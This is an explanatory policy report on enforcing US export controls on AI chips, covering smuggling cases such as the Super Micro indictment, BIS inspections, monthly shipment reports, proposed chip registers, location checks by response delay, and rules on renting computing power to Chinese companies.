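A similar check apparently failed in Taiwan, where prosecutors brought a case in August 2026. According to Focus Taiwan, buyers had to be on a list approved by Nvidia, and for orders of more than eight servers, staff from the two supplying companies had to inspect the site. The defendants allegedly won approval for 130 servers at a telecoms company that they knew lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. A typical server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about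 1.3 megawatts, not counting cooling. An inspector can compare that figure with the site's electricity connection before any servers arrive.

### The TSMC chips inside Huawei's processor

Huawei obtained chips differently, by having them made through an intermediary. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design, and US rules have barred it from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, in Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

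US officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. One intermediary may therefore have supplied Huawei with more AI dies than smugglers brought into China as finished Nvidia chips in 2024. Grunewald and Fist noted in mid-2025 that TSMC was under investigation.

Visits to data centres in Southeast Asia could not have revealed this diversion, because the dies never went there. The teardown revealed it, but only once the dies were in a Huawei product that somebody could buy and open. TSMC was in a better position to notice earlier, because it had the design in its own factory and could have asked why a small customer needed so many large AI dies.

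### How many places BIS can visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of these controls, can send officers to confirm that the approved user has the exported item. It makes some of these end-use checks before granting a licence and others after shipment, and chooses sites based on the risk it sees in the buyer, the goods and the route. It has reported more than 1,000 checks in a typical recent year, but these cover every kind of controlled goods. If a sale to Malaysia needs no licence, no application prompts a check, and BIS has to notice the shipment in some other way.

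BIS has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. In May 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Grunewald and Fist calculate that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what the agency spends on enforcement in a year.

China is the most important country that restricts the checks. Chinese law and an agreement with the United States reportedly limit what BIS can investigate there. Since 2022, BIS has threatened companies with trade restrictions if their government blocks a check for more than 60 days, but it can't threaten a buyer whose name it doesn't know. To detect diverted chips, officers mostly have to show that the chips are missing from the country where they should be.

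The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million it had in 2025. If the number of officers in Asia grew proportionally, it would rise from six to 14. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that even this budget would not be enough. They would reserve visits for high-risk exports and let private auditors do part of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

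Video inspections would be cheaper than in-person visits, and an officer in Washington could carry out several in a day, but smugglers could also stage them more easily. The case prosecutors brought in March 2026 suggests that determined smugglers will try to stage in-person visits too.

### The Super Micro indictment

Prosecutors charged three men with links to Super Micro: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men used a company in Southeast Asia as the supposed end user. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Between late April and mid-May 2025, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China, equivalent to about 10,000 chips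 at $50,000 each.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Liaw's trial is due in March 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

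The first recorded warning came from Super Micro's own compliance staff, who put shipments on hold and started audits as the customer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang helped to produce false leases showing enough data-centre space for the servers. The staff had apparently asked, rightly, whether the customer had room for what it was buying, but their checks were vulnerable to interference because Liaw and Chang worked for the same company.

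In August 2025 Super Micro audited the customer's stock. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers. When the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, inspected in December, the defendants allegedly presented some of the same replicas with serial-number labels attached. Prosecutors also say Sun lied to the officials, according to *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. He pleaded guilty to four charges, including obstruction of justice.

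The Justice Department calls the replicas an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether they fooled the inspectors. The indictment followed about three months later. The visit may have supplied evidence, or investigators may already have suspected the customer. Even if the inspectors recognised the replicas immediately, their visit came about seven months after the shipments of spring 2025, too late to keep those servers out of China. The company's August audit, about three months after the shipments, was also too late.

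### What a count of labels can establish

A label with the right serial number is not reliable evidence of which chip is inside the box. IAEA inspectors can expose dummy fuel assemblies by measuring their radiation. Similarly, an inspector can rule out replica chips by switching on the server and checking that they perform computations as H100s would. Inspectors can also authenticate modern Nvidia chips cryptographically, which is much harder to fake than a label.

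A few such tests can reveal replicas that an inspector would miss by reading every label, if the labels look right. Suppose a warehouse should contain 1,000 servers, but 100 of them are replicas. By the sampling formula for nuclear stores, an inspector who tests 23 servers chosen at random has about a 90% chance of including at least one replica. If all 1,000 are replicas, a single test is enough.

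Servers in sealed boxes are hard to test because they need power and cooling to run. Finding them still in their boxes is a reason for suspicion, though. A company may store servers for a few weeks while it waits for a data centre, but it has little reason to leave thousands of $50,000 chips idle for months.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test that the equipment works, examine labels for tampering and check who is showing them around. In the Super Micro case, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. These precautions would make replicas much less useful, but finding a working server proves only that it was there on the day of the visit. The owner could ship it to China the following week, or leave it where it is and rent it to a Chinese customer.

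Inspectors also need to know which servers should be at the site. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these record what exporters shipped over time, not what a customer holds now. Its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep an inventory. Only certain pre-approved data centres must keep one and report to BIS twice a year. At any other site, inspectors may find 800 working servers and be unable to tell whether there should be 1,000.

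## Monthly chip export reports and proposals for a chip register

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to collect part of the list that its inspectors had lacked. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. As an interim final rule, it took effect on publication, on 19 November, but BIS is collecting comments and may still change it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

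The licence requirement closes a gap that smugglers had used for years, because officials should now learn a buyer's name before the first server ships. They decide on each licence individually, considering how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates with BIS.

### What exporters must file each month

Section 743.10 of the export regulations assigns the reporting duty to the exporter for a shipment from the United States, the re-exporter for one from a third country, or the transferor if the chips change hands within one of the five countries. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the required fields. The table applies them to an invented shipment from a Taiwanese server maker to the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company.

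| Required field | Example | What BIS could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Every party, its role and its parent's headquarters, including the ultimate parent of the recipient and end user | Server maker, distributor, Malaysian subsidiary, American parent | Company registers |
| Final destination, and any end user other than the recipient | A data centre in Johor | The site's electricity supply |
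| Control-list number, product name and stock-keeping number | 3A090.a, H100 | The manufacturer's catalogue |
| Total processing performance | About 15,800 per chip | Published specifications |
| Quantity | 2,000 | Other suppliers' reports on the same user |
| Date | 8 December 2026 | Customs records |

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The report on the invented shipment would be due on 4 January 2027, 27 days after the chips left. If shipments are spread evenly over the month, the average delay is about 16 days. The average is about 106 days under the Additional Protocol and about nine months under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

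BIS has used similar reports before. Under a rule in the eCFR, the official online edition of US regulations, exporters that ship high-performance computers to listed countries must report each shipment by the end of the following month.

The new reports partly duplicate information the government already has about shipments from American ports. Avellar and Grunewald explain that exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and that BIS can read these filings. But manufacturers assemble many AI servers in Asia, and these may never pass through an American port. The most useful new information will probably come from re-exporters and transferors.

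BIS can also add up the chips reported by different suppliers. Suppose three suppliers each report 2,000 H100s for the same data centre. Each order looks reasonable to the company that fills it, but together the 6,000 chips make up 750 eight-chip servers, which draw up to about 7.5 megawatts before cooling. If the site has only 5 megawatts, BIS has a reason to ask, within weeks of the last shipment, where the rest of the chips are going.

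### What the reports leave out

The monthly report would have covered few of the known smuggling cases, because it is a condition of the exemption, which applies only to American recipients. The supposed buyers in the Thai and Super Micro cases were Asian companies, so exporters would now need a licence to sell to them. American recipients may well be the largest buyers in the five countries, but other buyers have caused more concern.

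A smuggler could try to get the exemption by giving a Singapore company an American parent. Janford Realtor, the Florida front company that never took part in a property deal, shows that this need not be difficult. The exemption would then depend on the exporter naming that parent in a monthly report, and an official could look up the parent and ask why an estate agency needs 400 AI chips. This check works only if an honest exporter files the report. A smuggler who is also the exporter may file a false report or none at all.

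The monthly report fields listed by Greenberg Traurig do not include serial numbers. A stock-keeping number identifies a model, so 2,000 identical chips have the same number. If a journalist found an H100 in Shenzhen, BIS could not tell from the monthly reports who had received that chip. The manufacturer might know, and BIS could ask, as the inspectors in Iraq asked toolmakers.

The reports record what exporters shipped, but nobody has to report afterwards whether the chips are still where they were sent. The reports start on 19 November 2026, so they also don't count the many thousands of chips that were already in the five countries by then.

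Finally, the recipient does not have to file a matching report. Malaysia may partly fill this gap. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that the country's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia shared the figures, BIS could compare them with what exporters reported. Both governments would first have to agree whether to count chips or servers, and in which month to count a shipment that leaves in one year and arrives in the next. Without such rules, the figures would often fail to match, as happens in seven out of ten comparisons of chemical declarations.

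### Reports by data centres and chip factories

BIS required approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year until the new rule removed this duty. From October 2024, a data centre could apply for advance approval as a "validated end user" and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to provide detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists this authorisation among the measures BIS has now abolished.

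An inventory and a shipment report are more useful together than alone. The inventory comes from the holder, who may have something to hide, but the exporter's figures limit how far the holder can understate its purchases. BIS could demand inventories as a condition of a licence, but it would have to amend the licence exemption to demand them from the exempt American companies.

Chip factories have their own reporting duty. In January 2025, about three months after TSMC-made dies were discovered in Huawei's processor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. BIS had concluded that a factory could not rely on a customer's description of the customer's chip. Factories must therefore presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

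One way to do so is for the factory, or an approved packaging company, to confirm that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The estimate is simple:

transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × area in square millimetres

At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 400 square millimetres is counted as having 40 billion transistors, so the presumption still applies. The factory knows the transistor density of its own process and can measure the die's area, so the customer has little opportunity to lie about either figure.

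The presumption also does not apply if the designer is on BIS's list of approved companies, or is an "authorised" designer from Taiwan or certain allied countries. For sales to authorised designers who are not on the approved list, the factory must report the products and quantities every quarter. It must also complete a vetting form of 21 yes-or-no questions and explain how it resolved each warning sign. The questions cover whether the customer lacks a website, the order is too large for a company of its size, a freight forwarder is the final destination, or someone in an unrelated country is paying.

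The answer to the last two questions would have been "yes" for ALX Solutions, the Californian exporter that allegedly shipped to freight forwarders and received money from Hong Kong and China. But the form is for chip designers, and Greenberg Traurig's list for the monthly export report has no field for payments. Adding one would take the exporter little effort, since it knows who paid.

| Duty | Who reports | What the report covers | Longest delay |
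|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly chip report | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Shipments to American companies in five countries | About a month |
| High-performance computer report | Exporter | Shipments to listed countries | About two months |
| Factory report | Chip factory | Sales to designers that BIS has not yet approved | About four months |
| Data-centre report, now abolished | Data-centre operator | The operator's own inventory and compliance | Over six months |

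### A ledger for chips

If the owner's stock and the exporter's shipments were both on record, BIS could calculate a balance for each data centre, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Suppose an operator starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and retires 50. It should then have 11,950. If an inspector counts only 11,600, then 350 chips are unaccounted for.

missing = opening stock + received − retired − counted = 10,000 + 2,000 − 50 − 11,600 = 350

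At about $50,000 per chip including the server, the missing equipment is worth $17.5 million. In a plutonium plant, a shortfall of 3% could be measurement error, as the long investigations at Tokai showed. Chips are whole objects, so an accurate count has no such error. The 350 missing chips could still have an innocent explanation. Some may be away for repair or in a locked room the inspector did not see, and others may have been entered in the books before they reached the hall. BIS can easily test each explanation if it knows which 350 chips are missing.

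A dishonest operator would probably falsify the number of retired chips, because exporters can confirm deliveries but no second party reports discarded chips. Failure rates provide a rough check. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 11,950 chips would replace about 54, so 50 retirements are plausible. If the operator said that the missing 350 had broken too, the failure rate would be more than seven times the study's. The study covered only about five replacements a year, so another data centre's rate could differ considerably, but a gap this large would justify asking to see the broken chips.

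The monthly report supplies only the 2,000 chips received. Someone else has to provide the opening stock, the retirements and the count.

### From a ledger to a register

A chip register would have an entry for each chip with its serial number, owner and location, and the owner would update the entry at every transfer. In 2023, Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a register with random checks, and Avellar and Grunewald have now worked out how BIS could run one.

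Serial numbers let inspectors check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of a large stock is missing, 45 random checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 45 are present is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. In the ledger example only 2.9% are missing, so the inspector needs about 78 checks. The same reasoning applies to sampling in a nuclear store.

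The inspector has to choose serial numbers from the register before looking for the chips. An inspector who instead picks 45 chips from the racks will find all 45 present, however many others have gone to China. A monthly report that lists only a model number and a quantity gives the inspector no serial numbers to choose from. The sample should also cover 45 different servers, because smugglers usually take whole servers and checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one.

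Avellar and Grunewald propose a way for BIS to check chips without travelling. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would examine each chip and return it. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request came.

The two-day deadline is less strict than it looks, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. However, the chips now belong to the smuggler's customer and are probably running in that customer's data centre. The smuggler might be able to get one back in time, but retrieving every chip BIS chooses would be expensive. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring the owner to use an established courier, which would also leave a record of where the parcel started.

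They expect these requests to add only a small fraction to the swaps that data centres already carry out, but this depends on how many chips BIS asks for. Forty-five requests a year would involve only 0.4% of the chips held by the operator in the example, but would almost match its 54 ordinary replacements. BIS could lend the owner a replacement chip while it examines the original.

A register has to cover resale, because that is when most diversion happens. Chips may pass from the designer to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and many small resellers operate around the world. American law applies to foreign resellers too, but BIS would need help from them and their governments to keep the register current. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the chips.

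A lighter duty would require owners to notify BIS before they transfer more than a certain number of chips abroad, say 100. BIS would receive far fewer notices, but a smuggler could avoid the duty by sending 400 chips in five lots of 80. The IAEA's model agreement addresses a similar temptation for nuclear exporters by adding together shipments to the same country within three months. Smugglers would not file honest notices anyway, so the duty would help mainly after somebody found the chips. The missing notice would itself be a breach, and prosecutors would not have to prove where the owner had meant to send the chips.

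### How reliable each check is

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten ways of verifying chip exports. The table shows those that concern where the chips are and who bought them.

| Check | Effectiveness | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Forged papers and obscure company structures |
| Stricter know-your-customer checks | Medium | Incomplete data about owners; no monitoring after the sale |
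| Video inspections | Medium | Staged scenes and AI-generated video |
| On-site inspections | High | Cost and labour |
| Random return requests | High | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Location checks by response delay | High | No information until the chips are running |

The researchers considered three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers set up to resell chips. A rating of "high" means that all three would find the check difficult to evade, and "low" means that an adversary with moderate resources could defeat it alone. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement rather than tests, and cover only methods that BIS could introduce within about a year.

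The ranking seems right, but "high" is not a detection probability. Nobody has yet used random return requests to enforce export controls. On-site inspections get the top rating, but that makes sense only if inspectors switch the servers on, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly prepared replicas for an inspection.

Documents have the lowest rating in the table, but that rating applies to documents used as the only check. They also provide the list of expected chips that on-site inspections and return requests depend on.

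They recommend combining the methods in layers. Automatic location checks would run continuously, periodic video inspections would confirm the results, and officers would visit high-risk sites or places where something looked wrong. If 350 registered chips stopped responding to location checks on 1 March, BIS could ask for a live video of their racks that week and send an officer if the operator had no good explanation. With yearly visits alone, the next inspection would be six months away on average.

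### Measuring location by response delay

Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message that only the holder of the key can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

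If a chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most about 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

A smuggler can easily slow a chip's answer by sending it on a detour, which hides where the chip is but cannot make a distant chip look close. A fast private line can make a distant chip look close if the landmark assumes the speed of ordinary internet traffic, which is well below the physical limit. BIS could prevent this by accepting only very quick answers, but it would then need landmarks near every large data centre, or chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the test. Somebody who took control of a landmark could also falsify its measurements.

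The method costs little by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips.

The method does not detect diversion during shipping or storage, because chips cannot respond while they are in a box. BIS also needs a register to know which chips should respond. If 11,600 chips respond, that is suspicious only if BIS knows there should be 11,950. With the serial numbers, BIS can ask about each chip that did not respond, which makes it harder to remove a few each month and blame ordinary outages.

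### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Nvidia has said that its location software is optional, and a smuggler is unlikely to switch it on. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald reported no later step in September.

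American chipmakers oppose the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that costly, unproven features could undermine global trust in American semiconductors.

The largest AI chipmaker is developing a location check, which makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible. It is fairer to call them untested, because a prototype does not show how often the system would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of chips. The bill requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so the government could begin with a trial. Location checks are also estimated to cost little compared with the $450 million that the administration has requested for BIS. Return requests would cost more, since embassies would need secure storage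 and trained staff.

If an outside server can contact a chip, buyers may worry that attackers could use the same connection to get in, and foreign customers may suspect that the US government could use it to switch their chips off. Avellar and Grunewald propose a narrow connection that answers location requests and has little contact with the rest of the chip. This design is sensible, but customers cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it follows the design. Independent experts would have to examine the software and publish their findings.

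A register could also expose commercial secrets by showing how much computing power each company has and where. Competitors would like to have this information, and it could help a thief or saboteur choose a target. The US government already keeps export filings confidential for commercial and security reasons and could treat the register the same way. It could also store owners' exact addresses separately from the serial numbers. Location checks add little to this risk because they reveal only a chip's approximate location, not what it is computing.

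Forged records are the most serious problem, because a register entry is only a claim. A smuggler can invent a buyer or find a complicit one to confirm that the chips arrived, so requiring both parties to confirm each transfer would expose a lie only if one of them were honest. But the registered owner must produce any chip that BIS names, and the chip must authenticate itself with its key, so a replica with the right label would fail. The smuggler would therefore have to keep the real chips within reach and could not deliver them to China.

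A Chinese company may not need chips delivered to it, because it can use them over the internet while they stay in their registered racks and pass every location check.

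## Cloud access: reporting who uses the computing power

A company can train a model on somebody else's chips by sending its data and code to a data centre over the internet and downloading the result. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about two minutes.

Suppose BIS licenses 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia, and the operator later rents them to a company in Shenzhen that could not have bought them. An inspector who switches on every server will find 1,000 genuine chips at the right address. The export records will also be accurate, because they list the buyer and any end user the exporter knew of at the time of export. The chips have a new user but the same owner and location, so only a record of users can reveal the diversion.

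Since October 2023, BIS has restricted chip exports to any country if the chips are "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The restriction also covers Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, whose applications BIS normally refuses. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention renting computing power. Demand for chips grew in neighbouring countries, where data centres could serve Chinese customers remotely.

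According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Singapore-based company Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US agencies are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean police also checked the company on site.

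### Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Providers would have kept most of this information themselves, but would have had to report to BIS within 15 days if a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

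A second proposal, in September 2024, would have required American companies to report quarterly if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a cluster would have needed about 50,000 of them to reach the threshold. A foreign customer renting a few thousand chips would have been far below either threshold.

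President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for both sets of reports. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before BIS had adopted either proposal. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. Neither proposal would have covered an independent foreign provider that bought its own chips.

A narrower requirement did take effect on 15 January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS reviews applications to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, provided the applicant supplies extra information. The applicant must list the intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries. It must also obtain a description of how the buyer checks its customers and send it to BIS.

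BIS receives this list before the chips leave, so the list could reveal a prohibited user earlier than any inspection. But it covers only the users the buyer plans to have at that point, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it. A buyer that rents out the chips must agree not to pass trained models to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, which gives the buyer some reason to keep the list complete. The case-by-case policy is still in force, but it applies only to chips going to China or Macau, so a data centre in Malaysia does not have to supply such a list.

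### The data-centre control of November 2026

The rule that introduced monthly chip reports in November 2026 also added section 744.24, on rented computing power, to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. "Knowledge" includes being aware that this is highly probable. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

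The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Exceeding the threshold of 12,000,000 therefore takes 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96). The table lists the number needed for newer chips, calculated from National Law Review's TPP figures.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
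| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573.6 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.3 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.2 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3.1 | 4 |

A provider needs 95 eight-chip servers to hold 758 H100s. They cost about $38 million at $50,000 per chip and draw just under one megawatt before cooling. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new control can apply to a customer that uses only a small part of such a building. It can also apply to customers using far less computing power than the biggest AI projects. 757 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

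TPP measures speed, so whether a customer exceeds the threshold depends on how many chips it can use at once, not on how long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it.

An operator cannot avoid the control by putting 400 H100s in each of two buildings that share work over a network, because BIS counts such "linked data centers" together, even if the link is purely digital. If the buildings operate separately, each provides only 6.3 million TPP. Separation would be awkward for a customer training one large model across all 800 chips, but not for a customer using a model to answer users' questions, because each building can handle its own share.

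The control also covers indirect customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that a licence may be needed if the customer comes from an unaffected country but trains or supplies models for a user in China. If an Irish company rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shenzhen, the provider has to find out both who owns the company and whom it is working for.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. On this reading, chips are "for" a Chinese company if the company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The 2023 rule would therefore cover a Chinese customer using 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, although the 9.5 million TPP involved is below the new threshold. A customer using 1,000 of 10,000 H100s would exceed the new threshold, at 15.8 million TPP, with only a 10% share of the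 data centre.

### When the user changes after delivery

Providers may find new customers long after their chips arrive. National Law Review (2026) reports that a data centre must obtain BIS authorisation before it starts using installed chips for a restricted service. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips do not move. The duty applies even to an operator that had no part in importing them.

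A takeover could presumably have the same effect. If a Chinese group buys an Irish company that rents 800 H100s from a cloud provider, the account and the people logging in may stay the same, but the customer now has a Chinese parent company. The provider would notice only if it kept checking its customers' ownership throughout the rental.

Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient about the restriction on later uses, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The warning makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance of the restriction, but it gives BIS no information about the provider's customers.

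Data centres that were already providing a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The penalty for not doing so, as quoted by Morrison Foerster, is to "face future export restrictions". The licence requirement works somewhat like an initial declaration, because providers that apply identify themselves to BIS and reveal what they have been doing.

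Applying may be risky, however, because an application could provide evidence of past export violations. If a Chinese customer has been using more than half of a data centre since 2024, BIS regards the chip exports that made this possible as violations and wants the companies responsible to disclose them voluntarily. South Korea disclosed its old enrichment experiments when inspectors were about to gain access to the laboratories, but cloud providers do not face routine inspections of their customer lists, so some may decide to say nothing.

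### What BIS receives and what stays on file

Most of the information about who uses the chips stays with companies. An exporter must "obtain and be able to provide" enough information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies from the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer. The exporter does not have to send it to BIS after each sale.

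| Information | Who supplies or keeps it | When BIS gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application for a restricted service | Supplier or data centre | Before the shipment or change of use |
| Filing for a recommender system | Supplier | When the supplier uses the exemption |
| Intended remote users of H200-class chips in China or Macau | Exporter | With the licence application |
| The data centre's customer checks | Data centre and supplier | If BIS asks |
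| Warning about later uses | Supplier and recipient | If BIS asks |
| Customers that the data centre thinks are unaffected | Data centre | If BIS asks |

The supplier still has a strong reason to collect the records. If a data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that withholds this information on grounds of customer confidentiality may therefore have difficulty buying new chips.

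Section 744.24 requires a filing without a licence application only under its recommender exemption. A supplier needs no licence if it reports the arrangement to BIS and the Chinese customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks products or content for an online shop or social network. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

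BIS will therefore receive notices about chips used to recommend products, but no routine notice about an AI developer if the provider has overlooked its Chinese owner. The notices about recommendation systems could still be useful because they identify data centres with Chinese customers. The same chips can rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night, so BIS would need usage records or a visit to confirm that the exemption applied.

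### Two customers with one hidden owner

Suppose a server maker ships 1,000 H100s in January 2027 to a cloud provider in Japan that already has 4,000. Japan isn't one of the five countries where the rule introduced a licence requirement, so the shipment requires no monthly report. In March the provider rents 500 chips to a company in Singapore and 500 to a company in Ireland. Both companies belong to the same group in Shenzhen, but neither mentions this in its papers.

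computing power for one customer = 500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million TPP

computing power for both = 1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP

The provider needs a licence because the two companies together exceed the threshold. They use only 20% of its 5,000 chips, so BIS's 50% test does not apply. If the provider discovers one company's Chinese owner but not the other's, it will count 7.9 million TPP and wrongly conclude that it needs no licence. If it believes both companies' papers, it will count zero TPP.

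| Record | Who holds it | What it could reveal | When BIS would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's file on the provider | Server maker | Nothing about these customers, who signed up after the sale | If BIS asks |
| Customer-check files | Cloud provider | The same director, address or shareholder | If BIS asks, or if the provider applies for a licence |
| Invoices and payments | Cloud provider and banks | One account paying both bills | If BIS asks or investigators obtain the records |
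| Log-in and job records | Cloud provider | The same staff using both accounts, or one job running on all 1,000 chips | If BIS asks or investigators obtain the records |

Payments are probably the most useful record. In the ALX Solutions case, they pointed to Hong Kong and China. A group can register two companies with different directors fairly cheaply, but it still has to get money to both. If it also separates the payments, the log-in records might be the only remaining link between the companies.

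None of these records has to reach BIS by a set date. The next compulsory check may come when the provider buys more chips and the supplier has to ask about the provider's customers again. If that happens in January 2028, ten months after the rentals began, the supplier will notice the connection only if the provider gives it enough detail. If the provider buys no more chips covered by the rule, suppliers may never ask about these customers.

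A routine report could be much faster. Suppose BIS required providers to list, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, every customer renting more than 100 H100s, along with the customer's owners and the account that pays. If rentals started at random times, they would first be reported after about 75 days on average. BIS could search the lists for shared owners or accounts, but it would miss a group that used different owners and a different account for each customer.

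BIS would gain even more from reports if the two companies rented from different providers. Each provider would supply 7.9 million TPP, and as long as the data centres were not linked, neither would need a licence, even if both knew about the Chinese owner. The group would still have 1,000 chips, divided between two sites. BIS could discover this only by adding up reports from both providers, and no provider is required to send them.

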